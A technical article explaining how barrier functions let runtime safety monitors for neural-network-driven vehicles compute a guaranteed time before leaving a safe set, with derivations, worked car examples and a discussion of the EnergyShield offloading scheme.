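# Barrier-function safety monitors for neural network controllers and the time they guarantee before a system becomes unsafe

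## What does a barrier function tell a monitor, and what does it leave out?

A barrier function takes a machine's state (for a car, perhaps its position, heading and speed) and returns one number, which is positive inside a set of states that engineers have shown to be safe, zero at the edge of that set and negative outside it. Control engineers use such functions to prove that robots, aircraft and vehicles stay out of danger, and to correct the commands of neural networks that steer them. While the machine is running, a safety monitor can also convert the number into a length of time during which the machine cannot leave the safe set, even if no new command arrives. Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023) present this conversion as new in *EnergyShield*, a system for self-driving cars. Earlier monitors had used the function's current value only as a gauge of safety.

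### The control loop and the network inside it

Sensors measure the physical system, and a controller turns the measurement into an action, such as a steering angle. The action moves the system, and the sensors measure again. In a neural network controller, a trained network computes the action. The network runs on a computer, so it produces actions at intervals, and the time between consecutive actions is the sampling period, T. Odema and colleagues set T to 20 milliseconds in their driving simulations because the large image-recognition network in their controller needed about 16 milliseconds to process each camera frame on automotive hardware.

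The car keeps moving between updates, and the last action stays in force until the next one replaces it. Engineers call this held control or zero-order hold. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 60 centimetres during each 20-millisecond hold. If an update goes missing, the hold lasts longer.

Nothing in this loop guarantees that the network's actions are safe. Designers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. A high reward is evidence about the situations that came up in training, but it proves nothing about others. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) point out in *ShieldNN* that adding safety terms to the reward still does not give the trained controller a provable guarantee. Testing cannot easily provide one either. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems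 Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of tests.

Mathematical proofs exist for particular networks, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from aerospace engineers, says these controllers are often too complex for such proofs. It recommends leaving the network unverified and placing a much simpler component between the network and the machine. Engineers then verify only the simple component, and they need not repeat the work each time they retrain the network.

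### The safe set and the barrier condition

That component needs a definition of safety that excludes states where harm has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the crash. The safe set therefore has to be smaller than the set of harmless states, containing only those from which some available action can keep the machine out of harm indefinitely.

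Their car and wall make a convenient worked example, here with invented numbers. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second, and suppose the designer counts on brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. A full stop then takes v²/10 metres. The barrier function

h = d − v²/10

is the distance left over after such a stop. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres. At the same speed and 30 metres from the wall, h is −10: the car has touched nothing and is already outside the safe set.

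A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. The property depends on both the system and its controller, since a bad controller can drive the system out of the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic test to Nagumo in the 1940s. If h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing over time at any point on the boundary.

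As a rule for choosing actions, Nagumo's test comes too late, because it puts no limit on anything until the machine is exactly at the edge. One could demand instead that h never decrease anywhere. That would be safe and far too strict: the car could never use up any of its 20 spare metres, so it could hardly approach the wall at all. The modern barrier condition lies between the two. It requires, throughout the safe set, that

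rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that grows with h and equals zero when h is zero. Deep inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. Nearer the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the edge it is nil, which is Nagumo's test again.

The simplest choice is α(h) = k·h for some constant k. The condition then means that h can fall no faster than exponentially. With k = 2 per second and a starting value of 20 metres, h must still be at least 2.7 metres after one second and 0.37 metres after two. This lower bound shrinks by the same proportion each second but never reaches zero, so h stays positive.

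All this assumes that in every state of the set, the machine has some action that meets the condition. The car can always meet it by braking at 5 metres per second squared, which holds h constant. Coasting makes h fall at v metres per second, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared makes it fall at 2v.

### Shields, and monitors that only report

A shield uses the barrier condition to filter the controller's output. In each state, the condition determines which actions are permitted. The shield of Ferlez and colleagues passes permitted actions unchanged and replaces forbidden ones with a safe steering command. It works with any memoryless controller because it needs only the state and the proposed action. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, it reduced collisions with obstacles by 99.4 to 100 per cent. Other shields solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the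 permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. An older design, the Simplex architecture, switches to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified when a limit is near, rather than making fine corrections.

A runtime monitor does not change what a system does by itself. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a complete safety filter as a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the controller when the action fails the monitor's check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, also states that detection alone cannot prevent harm. The time that a monitor calculates is therefore useful only if a shield or a backup controller can act when that time runs out.

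A shield cannot replace a monitor that measures time. The proof behind the barrier condition assumes that the controller revises its action continuously. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) stress in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety.

The car shows how an approved action can become unsafe if it is held too long. Suppose the car is 161 metres from the wall and travelling at 40 metres per second, so h = 161 − 160 = 1 metre, and k is 10 per second. The condition permits h to fall at up to 10 metres per second, and braking at 3.75 metres per second squared just satisfies it. If the controller revises the action every 20 milliseconds, h drops to 0.8 metres by the next update, the shield then requires slightly harder braking, and the car stays in the safe set. If no update comes and the car keeps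 braking at the same rate, h reaches zero after about 100 milliseconds. The shield was right to approve the action, but its yes-or-no check does not show how long the action stays safe.

Breeden and colleagues account for the gap between updates by tightening the condition by a margin calculated for a fixed sampling period. This works when the length of the hold is known in advance. A monitor for late or missing updates has to solve the reverse problem of determining how long an action already in force may continue.

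### A margin without a clock

The scale of h is arbitrary, so a large value does not necessarily mean that plenty of time remains. Multiplying the car's function by 10 raises a reading of 20 to 200 but gives the car no more time. The safe set is unchanged because positive values stay positive and zeros stay zero. With α(h) = k·h, the permitted actions are also unchanged, because the factor of 10 appears on both sides of the condition and cancels.

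Fixing the scale of h does not help much, because two cars with the same h can still have very different amounts of time before they leave the safe set. Take two coasting cars, each with an h of 1 metre. One is about 1.03 metres from the wall and moving at 0.5 metres per second. Its h falls at the same rate, so it leaves the safe set after 2 seconds. The other is the car at 161 metres, moving at 40 metres per second. Its h falls 80 times as fast and reaches zero after 25 milliseconds, little more than one sampling period.

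In this example h includes speed, but the barrier function in EnergyShield does not, so two cars at the same distance from an obstacle and at the same angle to it get the same score however fast they are going. Also, h is not in general the distance to the edge of the set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) has to assume separately that states with a slightly negative score lie close to the edge, because the definition of h does not ensure it.

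The time before a system leaves the safe set depends on the held action as well as the state. A car at 60 metres and 20 metres per second, where h is 20, leaves the set after 1.0 second if it is coasting and after 0.47 seconds if the held action is to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. If the held action is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops inside the set. A monitor that reports this time therefore needs both the state and the held action as inputs, and the one Odema and colleagues built takes both.

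### Which time the monitor has to bound

"Time until unsafe" can refer to at least three different times, which can be far apart. The coasting car, again starting 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, leaves the safe set after 1.0 second. The designer assumed the brakes could slow it by 5 metres per second squared. If the road is dry and they actually achieve 8, the car can still stop until it is 25 metres from the wall, so braking can prevent a crash until 1.75 seconds have passed. If the car keeps coasting, it hits the wall after 3.0 seconds.

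Traffic researchers have mostly measured the two later times. Time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits to Hayward in 1972, is the time until impact. Time to react, defined in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), is the time until the latest moment at which one of a list of manoeuvres, such as braking or steering, can still avoid the collision. Hobbs and colleagues describe a closely related measure in the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, a "time available" that is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. The developers chose 1.5 seconds as a design criterion based on flights in which test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable.

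When a neural network controller's next action may not arrive, the time that matters is the time until the machine leaves the safe set. Suppose a car saves energy by sending its network's computation to a nearby server, which engineers call offloading, and holds its last action while it waits. The server's reply is based on an old measurement, so the shield must correct it for the car's current state, but the shield's proof covers only states inside the safe set. Odema and colleagues warn that after the delay it may be "too late to apply adequate evasive steering", and the time left until a collision would not show this.

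The car is in the same position when the controller skips a computation, because an old action again stays in force and something must be able to recover afterwards. Switching to a backup controller also puts the car in this position. Engineers prove that the backup keeps the car safe from any state in a certain set, so the switch has to happen while the car is still in that set.

In the example, the second time would allow 0.75 seconds more, but to use it a monitor would need the full set of states from which recovery is possible, and engineers can rarely calculate that set for a complex machine. The backup would also have to respond perfectly. Between 1.0 and 1.75 seconds, the car can still be saved because the road happens to be dry, but the designer's proof does not cover that interval.

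### Bounding the exit time

The exit time is how long the machine takes to leave the safe set under a held action. A monitor can rarely calculate the exit time exactly, so it calculates a guaranteed lower bound, called the certified time.

The main tool is the Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much a function's value can change per unit of change in its input. At speeds up to 40 metres per second, changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second changes h by at most 8 metres, so 8 is a Lipschitz constant of h with respect to speed. From h = 20, with the distance fixed, the speed must therefore change by at least 20/8 = 2.5 metres per second before h can reach zero. For the car at 60 metres and 20 metres per second, the true figure is about 4.5 metres per second. The cap gives a lower figure because it treats h as if it were as steep at every speed as it is at top speed, but it requires no simulation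 of the journey. A time bound needs a second cap of this kind, on how quickly the machine's motion can change along the way.

A certified time is sound if it is never longer than the exit time, provided the stated assumptions hold. If a car will leave the safe set in 1.0 second, a certified time of 0.7 seconds is sound, but one of 1.1 seconds is unsound because it includes 0.1 seconds when the car is outside the safe set. Even a correct calculation can give the wrong certified time if the model misdescribes the brakes or the road.

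A certified time is conservative if it is sound but shorter than the exit time. The 0.7-second bound is 0.3 seconds too short, or 15 updates at 20 milliseconds each. A safe set can also be conservative, if it leaves out states from which the machine could have recovered. The designer's caution about the brakes had already removed another 0.75 seconds in this way. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that always returned zero would be sound in every state, but a car that relied on it could never wait for a reply.

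## How does a barrier value become a guaranteed time?

At the start of a hold, a monitor has the current state, the held action and a mathematical model of the machine. It could simulate the next few seconds to find when the machine would leave the safe set. *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Belta and Tron, 2019) points out, however, that exact simulation may be too slow for a controller that works in real time. The monitor instead assumes the worst case, in which the machine speeds up as quickly as its model permits and heads straight for the edge of the safe set. The certified time is how long the machine would take to get there.

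### The derivation

Let x be the state and f(x) its rate of change while the action is held constant, so that f depends only on the state. At the start of the hold, the state is x0, the barrier value is h0, and f has size ‖f0‖. We call the size of f the "state speed" because it measures how fast the whole state changes, which for a car includes both distance and road speed.

The calculation needs two Lipschitz constants. L_f limits how much f can change per unit of change in the state, and L_h does the same for h.

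Start with the state speed. As the state moves away from x0, its speed can rise by at most L_f for each unit of distance travelled. A higher speed then adds distance faster, which permits a still higher speed, much as compound interest earns interest on itself. Grönwall's inequality puts a ceiling on this kind of growth. If a quantity never exceeds a starting value c plus L times its own running total, it can never exceed c·exp(Lt). Here that means

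state speed after time t ≤ ‖f0‖ · exp(L_f t).

Adding up the speed over the hold gives the greatest distance the state can have travelled:

distance ≤ ‖f0‖ · (exp(L_f t) − 1) / L_f.

Yang and colleagues derive the same limit for the straight-line distance from x0. Since h falls by at most L_h per unit of distance,

h after time t ≥ h0 − L_h · ‖f0‖ · (exp(L_f t) − 1) / L_f.

The right-hand side reaches zero at

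t = (1/L_f) · ln(1 + L_f·h0 / (L_h·‖f0‖)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the certified time in its sharp form.

The certified time does not depend on the scale of h. Multiplying h by 10 multiplies both h0 and L_h by 10, so the factor cancels in the formula. If L_f is very small, the state speed hardly changes during the hold, and the formula reduces to h0/(L_h·‖f0‖), the margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can currently shrink. If ‖f0‖ is zero, the certified time is infinite because the state does not move under the held action.

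Once L_f·h0 is much larger than L_h·‖f0‖, the guaranteed time grows only logarithmically with h0, so a tenfold increase in h0 adds about 2.3/L_f seconds.

### Why the constants need to hold only inside the safe set

Many machines have no finite Lipschitz constant over all states. In the wall example, h = d − v²/10 gets steeper without limit as the speed v rises. An engineer can therefore supply constants only for some region. Using constants that hold inside the safe set to prove that the machine stays inside it may look circular.

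The argument avoids circularity by considering only the path up to the first exit. If the machine leaves the safe set, there is a first moment when h reaches zero. Every state before that moment is inside the set, so both constants apply and the inequality for h holds up to that moment, however f and h behave outside the set. The inequality shows that h cannot reach zero before the certified time.

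*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* similarly requires its constants to hold only along the paths the system can take. In practice a machine operates under several limits at once, such as limits on speed and distance, and the constants need to cover only the states that satisfy them all. If that region is closed and bounded, finite constants exist. However, the other limits must be enforced while an action is held. A constant calculated for speeds up to 40 metres per second does not cover a held action that accelerates the car past that speed.

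When a safe set has a hole, such as an obstacle, two safe states can lie on opposite sides of it, and the steepness of f inside the set does not limit how much f changes along the straight line between them. An engineer who takes L_f to be the steepest slope inside the set should therefore derive the bound along the system's path. Along the path, the state speed grows at a rate of at most L_f times itself, and h falls at a rate of at most L_h times the state speed. This gives the same formula and uses only slopes at states the machine visits.

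### The looser form

A simpler estimate of the distance assumes that the state moves for the whole hold at the highest speed it could reach by the end. The distance is then at most ‖f0‖·t·exp(L_f t), and the certified time solves

L_h · ‖f0‖ · t · exp(L_f t) = h0.

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate t here, because t appears both inside and outside the exponential. Mathematicians have a name for the function that undoes this combination: the Lambert W function, where W(q) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = q. Multiplying both sides by L_f and dividing by L_h·‖f0‖ gives

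t = (1/L_f) · W(q), with q = L_f·h0 / (L_h·‖f0‖).

The sharp form is (1/L_f)·ln(1 + q), with the same q. The two forms give nearly the same time when q is small. The sharp form's time is at most 38 per cent longer, when q is about 20, and the percentage slowly falls as q increases further. The sharp form needs no extra information and is no harder to compute, so there is little reason to prefer the looser one. EnergyShield (Odema et al.) nevertheless uses the looser form, with an additional factor of √2 on the left that shortens the time further.

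### Two small examples

As an example, consider a system whose state is a single number x with rate of change ẋ = x, so x grows faster the larger it gets. The system is safe while x is below 1, and it starts at x = 0.5. The barrier function is h = 1 − x, so its initial value h0 is 0.5. The initial state speed is also 0.5, and both Lipschitz constants equal 1.

The true path is 0.5·exp(t), which reaches 1 after ln 2 = 0.693 seconds. Here q is 1, and the sharp form gives the same time. The looser form gives W(1) = 0.567 seconds, or 0.451 seconds with the extra √2, which is about 65 per cent of the exit time.

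The sharp form matches the exit time because this system is the worst case the derivation allows. Its speed grows at the maximum rate, and it goes straight to the edge. One can build such a system for any values of h0, ‖f0‖, L_f and L_h, so no sound formula that uses only those four numbers can guarantee a longer time.

With the sign reversed, the system is ẋ = −x, and x shrinks more and more slowly. In this example, x starts at 1.1 and is safe above 0.1. The barrier function is h = x − 0.1, so h0 = 1.0, the initial state speed is 1.1, and both constants are again 1. The true path reaches 0.1 after ln 11 = 2.40 seconds. The sharp form gives ln(1 + 1/1.1) = 0.65 seconds, slightly more than a quarter of the true time.

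The bound is loose because a Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the machine's speed can change but not the direction of the change, so the derivation has to assume the machine is speeding up. A better bound for this system needs information about whether the machine is speeding up or slowing down.

### Two other ways to get a time

If an engineer can show that, under the held action, h never falls faster than M per second anywhere on the path inside the safe set, then h lasts for at least

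t = h0/M.

This doesn't use the state speed or either Lipschitz constant. In the shrinking example, x only decreases, so h falls by at most 1.1 per second, and the certified time is 1/1.1 = 0.91 seconds instead of 0.65. In the growing example, the fastest fall inside the safe set is 1 per second, which gives 0.50 seconds instead of 0.693. Either method can give the longer time, depending on the system, because M covers the worst state on the path, while the sharp form starts from the current speed.

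The car from the first section shows how large the difference can be. It was 161 metres from the wall, travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, and h was 1 metre. At that braking rate, h falls at no more than 10 metres per second, so h0/M is 0.1 seconds, which is almost exactly the exit time. The sharp form gives about 3 milliseconds.

Most of that loss arises because the general formula ignores the direction in which the state changes. It multiplies the largest slope of h by the whole state speed, as if all the change were in the steepest direction. For the car, h is steep in road speed, changing by up to 8 metres for each metre per second. But the state changes mainly in distance, at 40 metres per second, and h changes by only 1 metre per metre of distance. The result also depends on the units. If the engineer records road speed in decimetres per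 second and leaves distance in metres, the certified time rises from 3 to 14 milliseconds for the same car. Both figures are sound, but the units should be chosen with care when the state mixes quantities.

The barrier condition offers another route. It requires that h fall no faster than k·h per second. Suppose the held action misses this requirement, but never by more than δ, so that

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h − δ.

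The fastest fall that this allows is an exponential decay towards −δ/k, which crosses zero at

t = (1/k) · ln(1 + k·h0/δ).

As δ approaches zero, the guaranteed time goes to infinity, which is the usual guarantee of permanent safety. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes h0/δ, the same time that a limit M on how fast h can fall would give, with δ in place of M.

In the shrinking example, h falls at exactly h + 0.1 per second. With k = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives ln 11 = 2.40 seconds, the true exit time. The condition accounts for h falling more slowly near the edge, which bounds based on Lipschitz constants ignore. In the growing example, h falls faster near the edge, so with a positive k the guaranteed time can approach 0.50 seconds but not reach it.

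| Times in seconds | ẋ = x, safe below 1 | ẋ = −x, safe above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True exit time | 0.693 | 2.40 |
| Sharp form | 0.693 | 0.65 |
| Looser form | 0.567 | 0.53 |
| Looser form with extra √2 | 0.451 | 0.42 |
| Limit M on the fall of h | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Barrier condition missed by at most δ | 0.50 | 2.40 |

Each of these is a lower bound on the same exit time, so a monitor that can compute several of them may use the longest and remain sound.

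*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* shows how a value for δ could be obtained. Its controller would satisfy the barrier condition if it updated continuously. When it holds an action between samples, that action was chosen for an earlier state, so the condition can fail. The shortfall is at most the product of the controller's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly an action can affect the rate of h, and the distance the state has moved since the last sample. That distance is at most the state's maximum speed times the length of the hold. Because δ would then depend on the hold, and the guaranteed time depends on δ, a monitor would have to find a time that satisfies both relations. If δ equals the hold in seconds, and h0 and k are both 1, that time is about 0.81 seconds.

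The paper instead uses the shortfall to find sampling rates that keep the system safe. It describes the guaranteed sampling times as conservative and the constants needed to calculate them as hard to find in practice, so it turns to event-triggered control. In this approach, a device monitors the state throughout the hold and requests a new action when the barrier condition is about to fail. This requires no time calculated in advance, but it does require continuous state measurements.

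Event triggers also need a proof that the time between updates cannot shrink toward zero. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) explains why this is harder to prove for safety than for steering a system to rest. A system coming to rest slows down as it approaches its target, but a system near the edge of its safe set may still be moving fast. The usual proof divides a margin by a maximum rate. In *Greedy Synthesis of Event- and Self-Triggered Controls with Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function* (2023), the minimum time between updates includes a term of the form ε/(M·L), where ε is the margin. This term has the same structure as h0/M, but it is used to bound the time between updates, not as a value for a monitor to report.

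### Self-triggered control

Control engineers calculated safe holding times from barrier functions several years before EnergyShield. They did this in self-triggered control, where the controller chooses an action and the time of its next update together. Yang and colleagues trace self-triggered control to a 2003 paper by Velasco, Fuertes and Marti. Much of the early work aimed at stability, and Yang and colleagues used barrier functions to keep the system safe between updates.

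The controller solves a small optimisation problem to find an action that satisfies the barrier condition and moves the system towards its goal. It then calculates a "safe period" for that action, which ends when the slack in the barrier condition could first reach zero. In the simple case, the slack is the rate of change of h plus k·h. The controller uses a limit on how far the state can have moved by time t to limit how quickly the slack can shrink, then solves for the time it could reach zero. If no formula gives that time, the controller uses a standard numerical root-finder. If there are several barrier functions, it uses the shortest safe period. It also calculates how long the action will keep bringing the system closer to its goal, and makes the next update at the earlier of the two times.

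Yang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly. The object started at position 6 with a velocity of 5 and had to reach position −7 without passing −10. A conventional controller that updated every 0.75 seconds overshot and passed −10 between the third and fourth second. The self-triggered controller updated more often as the object neared the limit and kept it from passing −10. Near the goal, its update interval settled at 0.3166 seconds, less than half the conventional controller's interval, so the test is better evidence of safety than of saved computation. A conventional controller that updated every 0.3 seconds might also have stayed within the limit. The simulation had no disturbances, and Yang and colleagues say that the method depends on an accurate model.

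The slack in the barrier condition can run out long before the machine leaves the safe set. The coasting car, 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, has h = 20 metres. With k = 2 per second, the condition allows h to fall at up to 40 metres per second, and it falls at 20. After half a second, h is down to 10 metres and the permitted rate is down to 20 metres per second, so no slack remains. The car leaves the safe set only after 1.0 second. If the held action is instead to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, h starts falling at 40 metres per second. The slack and the safe period are then both zero, although the exit time is 0.47 seconds.

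Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, took the safe period a step further and wrote it as a formula. In their setting the controller does not have a model in advance. It learns one from observations, along with a measure of how uncertain the model is, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. They require the action to satisfy the barrier condition with a margin ζ at the start, and then permit it to stay in force for up to

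(1/L) · ln(1 + L·ζ / ((χ·L + L_αh) · ‖ẋ‖)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the motion, χ limits the slope of h, L_αh is a Lipschitz constant for α(h), and ‖ẋ‖ is the state speed at the start. This is the sharp form with ζ in place of h0 and the bracketed constant in place of L_h.

The formula as printed appears to lack a term, because the rate of change of h depends on the slope of h as well as on the motion, and the slope can change along the path. For example, suppose x starts at 0 and rises at a constant 1 per second under the held action, with h = 1 − x²/2 and α(h) = 0.1·h. The initial margin is 0.1, and the formula permits a hold of about 1 second, because the motion is constant and L can be arbitrarily small. But the slope of h steepens, and the barrier condition fails after about 0.1 seconds. The machine stays in the safe set until 1.41 seconds, so this hold is safe, but the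 stated guarantee about the condition fails. A limit on the curvature of h would repair the guarantee. A bound on h itself does not need that limit, which is a practical advantage of starting from the barrier value.

Their simulation did not test the formula either. It used a pendulum, for which the control input affects h only through a second derivative. They left the holding time for such systems to future work. The controller updated every 0.01 seconds. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) later restated the result and evaluated the holding time for a vehicle with car-like steering.

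### Fixing the period and finding the margin

Most digital controllers run at a fixed rate, so engineers have more often asked how much margin makes a given sampling period T safe than how long a given margin guarantees safety. Both calculations use the same quantities, and the margins calculated for a fixed T show which estimates are more conservative than necessary.

Breeden and colleagues compare several margins that a controller can subtract from the barrier condition. An older one relies on exponential growth of the distance, as in the derivation above, but uses the top speed anywhere in the safe set instead of the current speed. When they tested it on a simple wheeled robot going around an obstacle of radius 10, with T = 0.1 seconds, the margin came to 1.3 × 10⁵⁰, which no robot could meet. Their published figures imply that the Lipschitz constant in the exponent was about 1,140 per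 second, so even a tenth of a second multiplied the estimate by exp(114).

The top speed already limits the distance to speed times T, so the exponential is unnecessary, and dropping it cut the margin to 570. Checking how much the barrier condition can change over one period, without splitting that change into separate Lipschitz constants, cut the margin to 0.69. Using a limit on the second derivative of h, which restricts how quickly the fall of h can steepen, cut it to 0.13. In another test, only the controllers that used the second derivative got through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

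The exponential is less conservative in a certified time because it multiplies the current speed, which may be well below the top speed. In the growing example, this gave 0.693 seconds, compared with 0.50. Still, when the Lipschitz constant is large, increasing h adds little time. With the robot's L_f of 1,140 per second, a tenfold increase in h would add at most about 2 milliseconds.

Running the second-derivative method in reverse also gives a time. If h is now h0 and falling at a rate c, and that rate can grow by at most η per second, then h after time t is at least h0 − c·t − η·t²/2. The certified time is when this bound reaches zero. For the coasting car, the rate is constant, so η is zero and the certified time is the exact exit time of 1.0 second. This method uses the direction in which h is changing, which the general formula did not account for in the braking car example.

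*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) applies the margin at the end of the hold. The controller predicts the state at the next sample and accepts an action only if h will then be at least δ, where δ is the largest slope of h times the top state speed times T. If h had fallen below zero during the hold, it could not have risen back to δ in the time left. The proof as written uses the bounds on slope and speed along the whole path, although the paper assumes them only inside the safe set. Applying the first-exit argument backwards from the end of the hold fixes this.

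The size of δ depends on the machine as well as the sampling rate. Tan and colleagues expect δ to be small because sampling is fast, but for the car near the wall, at speeds up to 40 metres per second and accelerations up to 5 metres per second squared, a 20-millisecond period requires a δ of about 6.5 metres. In that time, h can fall by no more than about 1.6 metres.

### Was the conversion new in 2023?

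Odema and colleagues claim the conversion as new, but their reference list includes neither Yang and colleagues nor Khojasteh and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues used a barrier function in 2019 to guarantee how long a held action remains safe, so the claim is wrong if it means that nobody had done this. Their controller recalculated the time from the current state at every update, and one of their aims was to avoid unnecessary computation. Khojasteh and colleagues published a logarithmic formula in the same year.

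A narrower reading is still correct, because both 2019 papers calculate how long the barrier condition will hold, whereas EnergyShield calculates how long h itself will remain positive. EnergyShield's time can be much longer. For the accelerating car, it is 0.47 seconds, while the time until the condition fails is zero. EnergyShield's time also exists for any held action, including one that already violates the condition.

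But the mathematical step between them is short. Multiplying Yang and colleagues' distance limit by L_h and setting the product equal to h0 gives the sharp form, which is a better bound than EnergyShield's. The application is a stronger argument for originality. In self-triggered control, the time determines when the controller must act again, whereas Odema and colleagues use it to decide whether a car has time to wait for a neural network running on a nearby server.

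## How was the bound applied to a car driven by a neural network?

A self-driving car uses large neural networks to interpret data from its cameras and other sensors, and the computers that run them use a lot of electricity. Odema and colleagues cite research suggesting that on-board computing can reduce a car's range by up to 15 per cent. Offloading the networks to a nearby server would save some of that energy. Modern wireless links can often return the server's reply in milliseconds, but some replies may arrive late.

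EnergyShield therefore sets a deadline for each request, based on the time for which the car is certified safe while holding its current action. If the reply has not arrived by then, the car's own computer takes over. The car still needs onboard hardware that can run everything, but it saves energy by using that hardware less often.

### The car and the obstacle

Odema and colleagues describe the car with the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the four wheels with one at the front and one at the back and ignores skidding. The state has three parts: the distance r from the obstacle to the car, the car's speed v, and an angle ξ that gives its heading relative to the obstacle. When ξ is 0 the car faces directly away from the obstacle, at 90 degrees it is side-on, and at 180 degrees it faces the obstacle. The state changes according to

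ṙ = v·cos(ξ − β)

ξ̇ = −(v/r)·sin(ξ − β) − (v/ℓ_r)·sin β

v̇ = a,

where a is the acceleration and ℓ_r is the distance from the car's centre of mass to its rear axle. The steering sets β, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre moves. Positive values of β turn the car left. In the second equation, ξ changes partly because the car moves around the obstacle and partly because it turns. The model assumes that the steering can jump from one angle to another instantly.

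The barrier function comes from ShieldNN, the earlier system by Ferlez and colleagues:

h = (σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r.

Here r̄ is the radius of a disc around the obstacle that the centre of the car must never enter. Ferlez and colleagues used 4 metres in their simulations, where a collision was possible only if the centre came within 2.3 metres. The number σ, between 0 and 1, controls how much extra room the car needs when it faces the obstacle. Setting h to zero gives the boundary of the safe set for each heading:

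r_min(ξ) = r̄ / (σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ).

ShieldNN uses r̄ = 4 metres and σ = 0.48, which puts the boundary of the safe set 4 metres from the obstacle for a car facing away, 4.7 metres for a car side-on and 7.7 metres for a car facing it. The extra distance gives the car the room it needs to turn. If σ were 0, the safe set would include a car 4.1 metres from the obstacle and facing it, which could not turn in time.

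Speed does not appear in h because steering alone determines the shape of the car's path in this model. A faster car follows the same curve in less time. The barrier function therefore works at any speed up to a chosen maximum, as long as something else enforces the maximum.

Not every pair of r̄ and σ gives a valid barrier function. Ferlez and colleagues prove that a valid pair exists for every car of this type, but their formula for finding one is much stricter than necessary. For the car in their simulations, with ℓ_r = 2 metres and front wheels that turn up to 45 degrees, it requires r̄ to be more than 10.5 metres. They therefore wrote a program that checks a proposed pair. It evaluates the barrier condition and its derivatives on a grid of headings and steering angles, then uses limits on their slopes to rule out violations between the grid points.

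The program also checks that the safe steering angles at each heading form a single interval. Ferlez and colleagues prove that any steering angle that satisfies the barrier condition on the boundary also satisfies it farther out at the same heading, so their shield needs only the heading to find the limits. The shield moves any steering angle outside the limits to the nearer limit. For a car facing the obstacle, β must be at least 24 degrees to one side, and its maximum is 26.6 degrees. A small neural network stores the limits as a series of straight lines.

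### One offloading period

The shield and the monitor both need the car's state, which a perception network extracts from the sensor data. The on-board computer takes up to one sampling period to run this network, so the latest state available is always one sample old.

Suppose the monitor allows the car to wait three samples for a reply. The schedule that Odema and colleagues give then runs as follows:

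| Sample | If a reply arrives at sample 12 | If no reply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The car measures its state on board | The car measures its state on board |
| 10 | The shield corrects the action, the monitor allows three samples, and the car sends its sensor data | The shield corrects the action, the monitor allows three samples, and the car sends its sensor data |
| 11 | The car holds the action | The car holds the action |
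| 12 | The car applies the server's action and runs both networks on board | The car holds the action |
| 13 | A new period begins | The deadline expires, and the car holds the action while it runs both networks on board |
| 14 | | A new period begins |

Both versions end with the on-board computer running the perception network and the controller once. The perception network has to run to give the shield and monitor a recent state for the next period. Offloading therefore reduces on-board computation but cannot eliminate it.

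Another component predicts how long the server will take. The car offloads only if the monitor allows at least one sample and the predicted delay is no longer than the permitted wait. Otherwise it runs the networks itself. A poor prediction may waste energy but does not affect safety, because it cannot extend the deadline.

A follow-up, *SEO* (2023), divides the networks that process sensor data into two groups. The safety guarantee depends on the critical group, whose outputs determine the deadline. Only the other networks, whose computations can wait, save energy, either by offloading or by a technique called gating. EnergyShield, in contrast, can offload perception too, as long as the car runs it locally before the shield and monitor need the result.

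### What the theorem says

The safety guarantee rests on five assumptions:

1. The obstacle is a fixed point, and the unsafe states are those within r̄ of it.
2. The car moves exactly as the bicycle model predicts, and each action stays constant for one sampling period.
3. At every sample the car receives sensor data from which the perception network recovers the exact state.
4. A neural network controller computes actions from the same data.
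5. The on-board computer can run both networks within one sampling period, so an action it computes takes effect one sample after the measurement.

The barrier function also needs a maximum speed, which Odema and colleagues set at 45 kilometres per hour (12.5 metres per second) in their simulations. Their model doesn't limit acceleration, so a separate speed controller has to keep the car below this maximum, even while the car holds an action.

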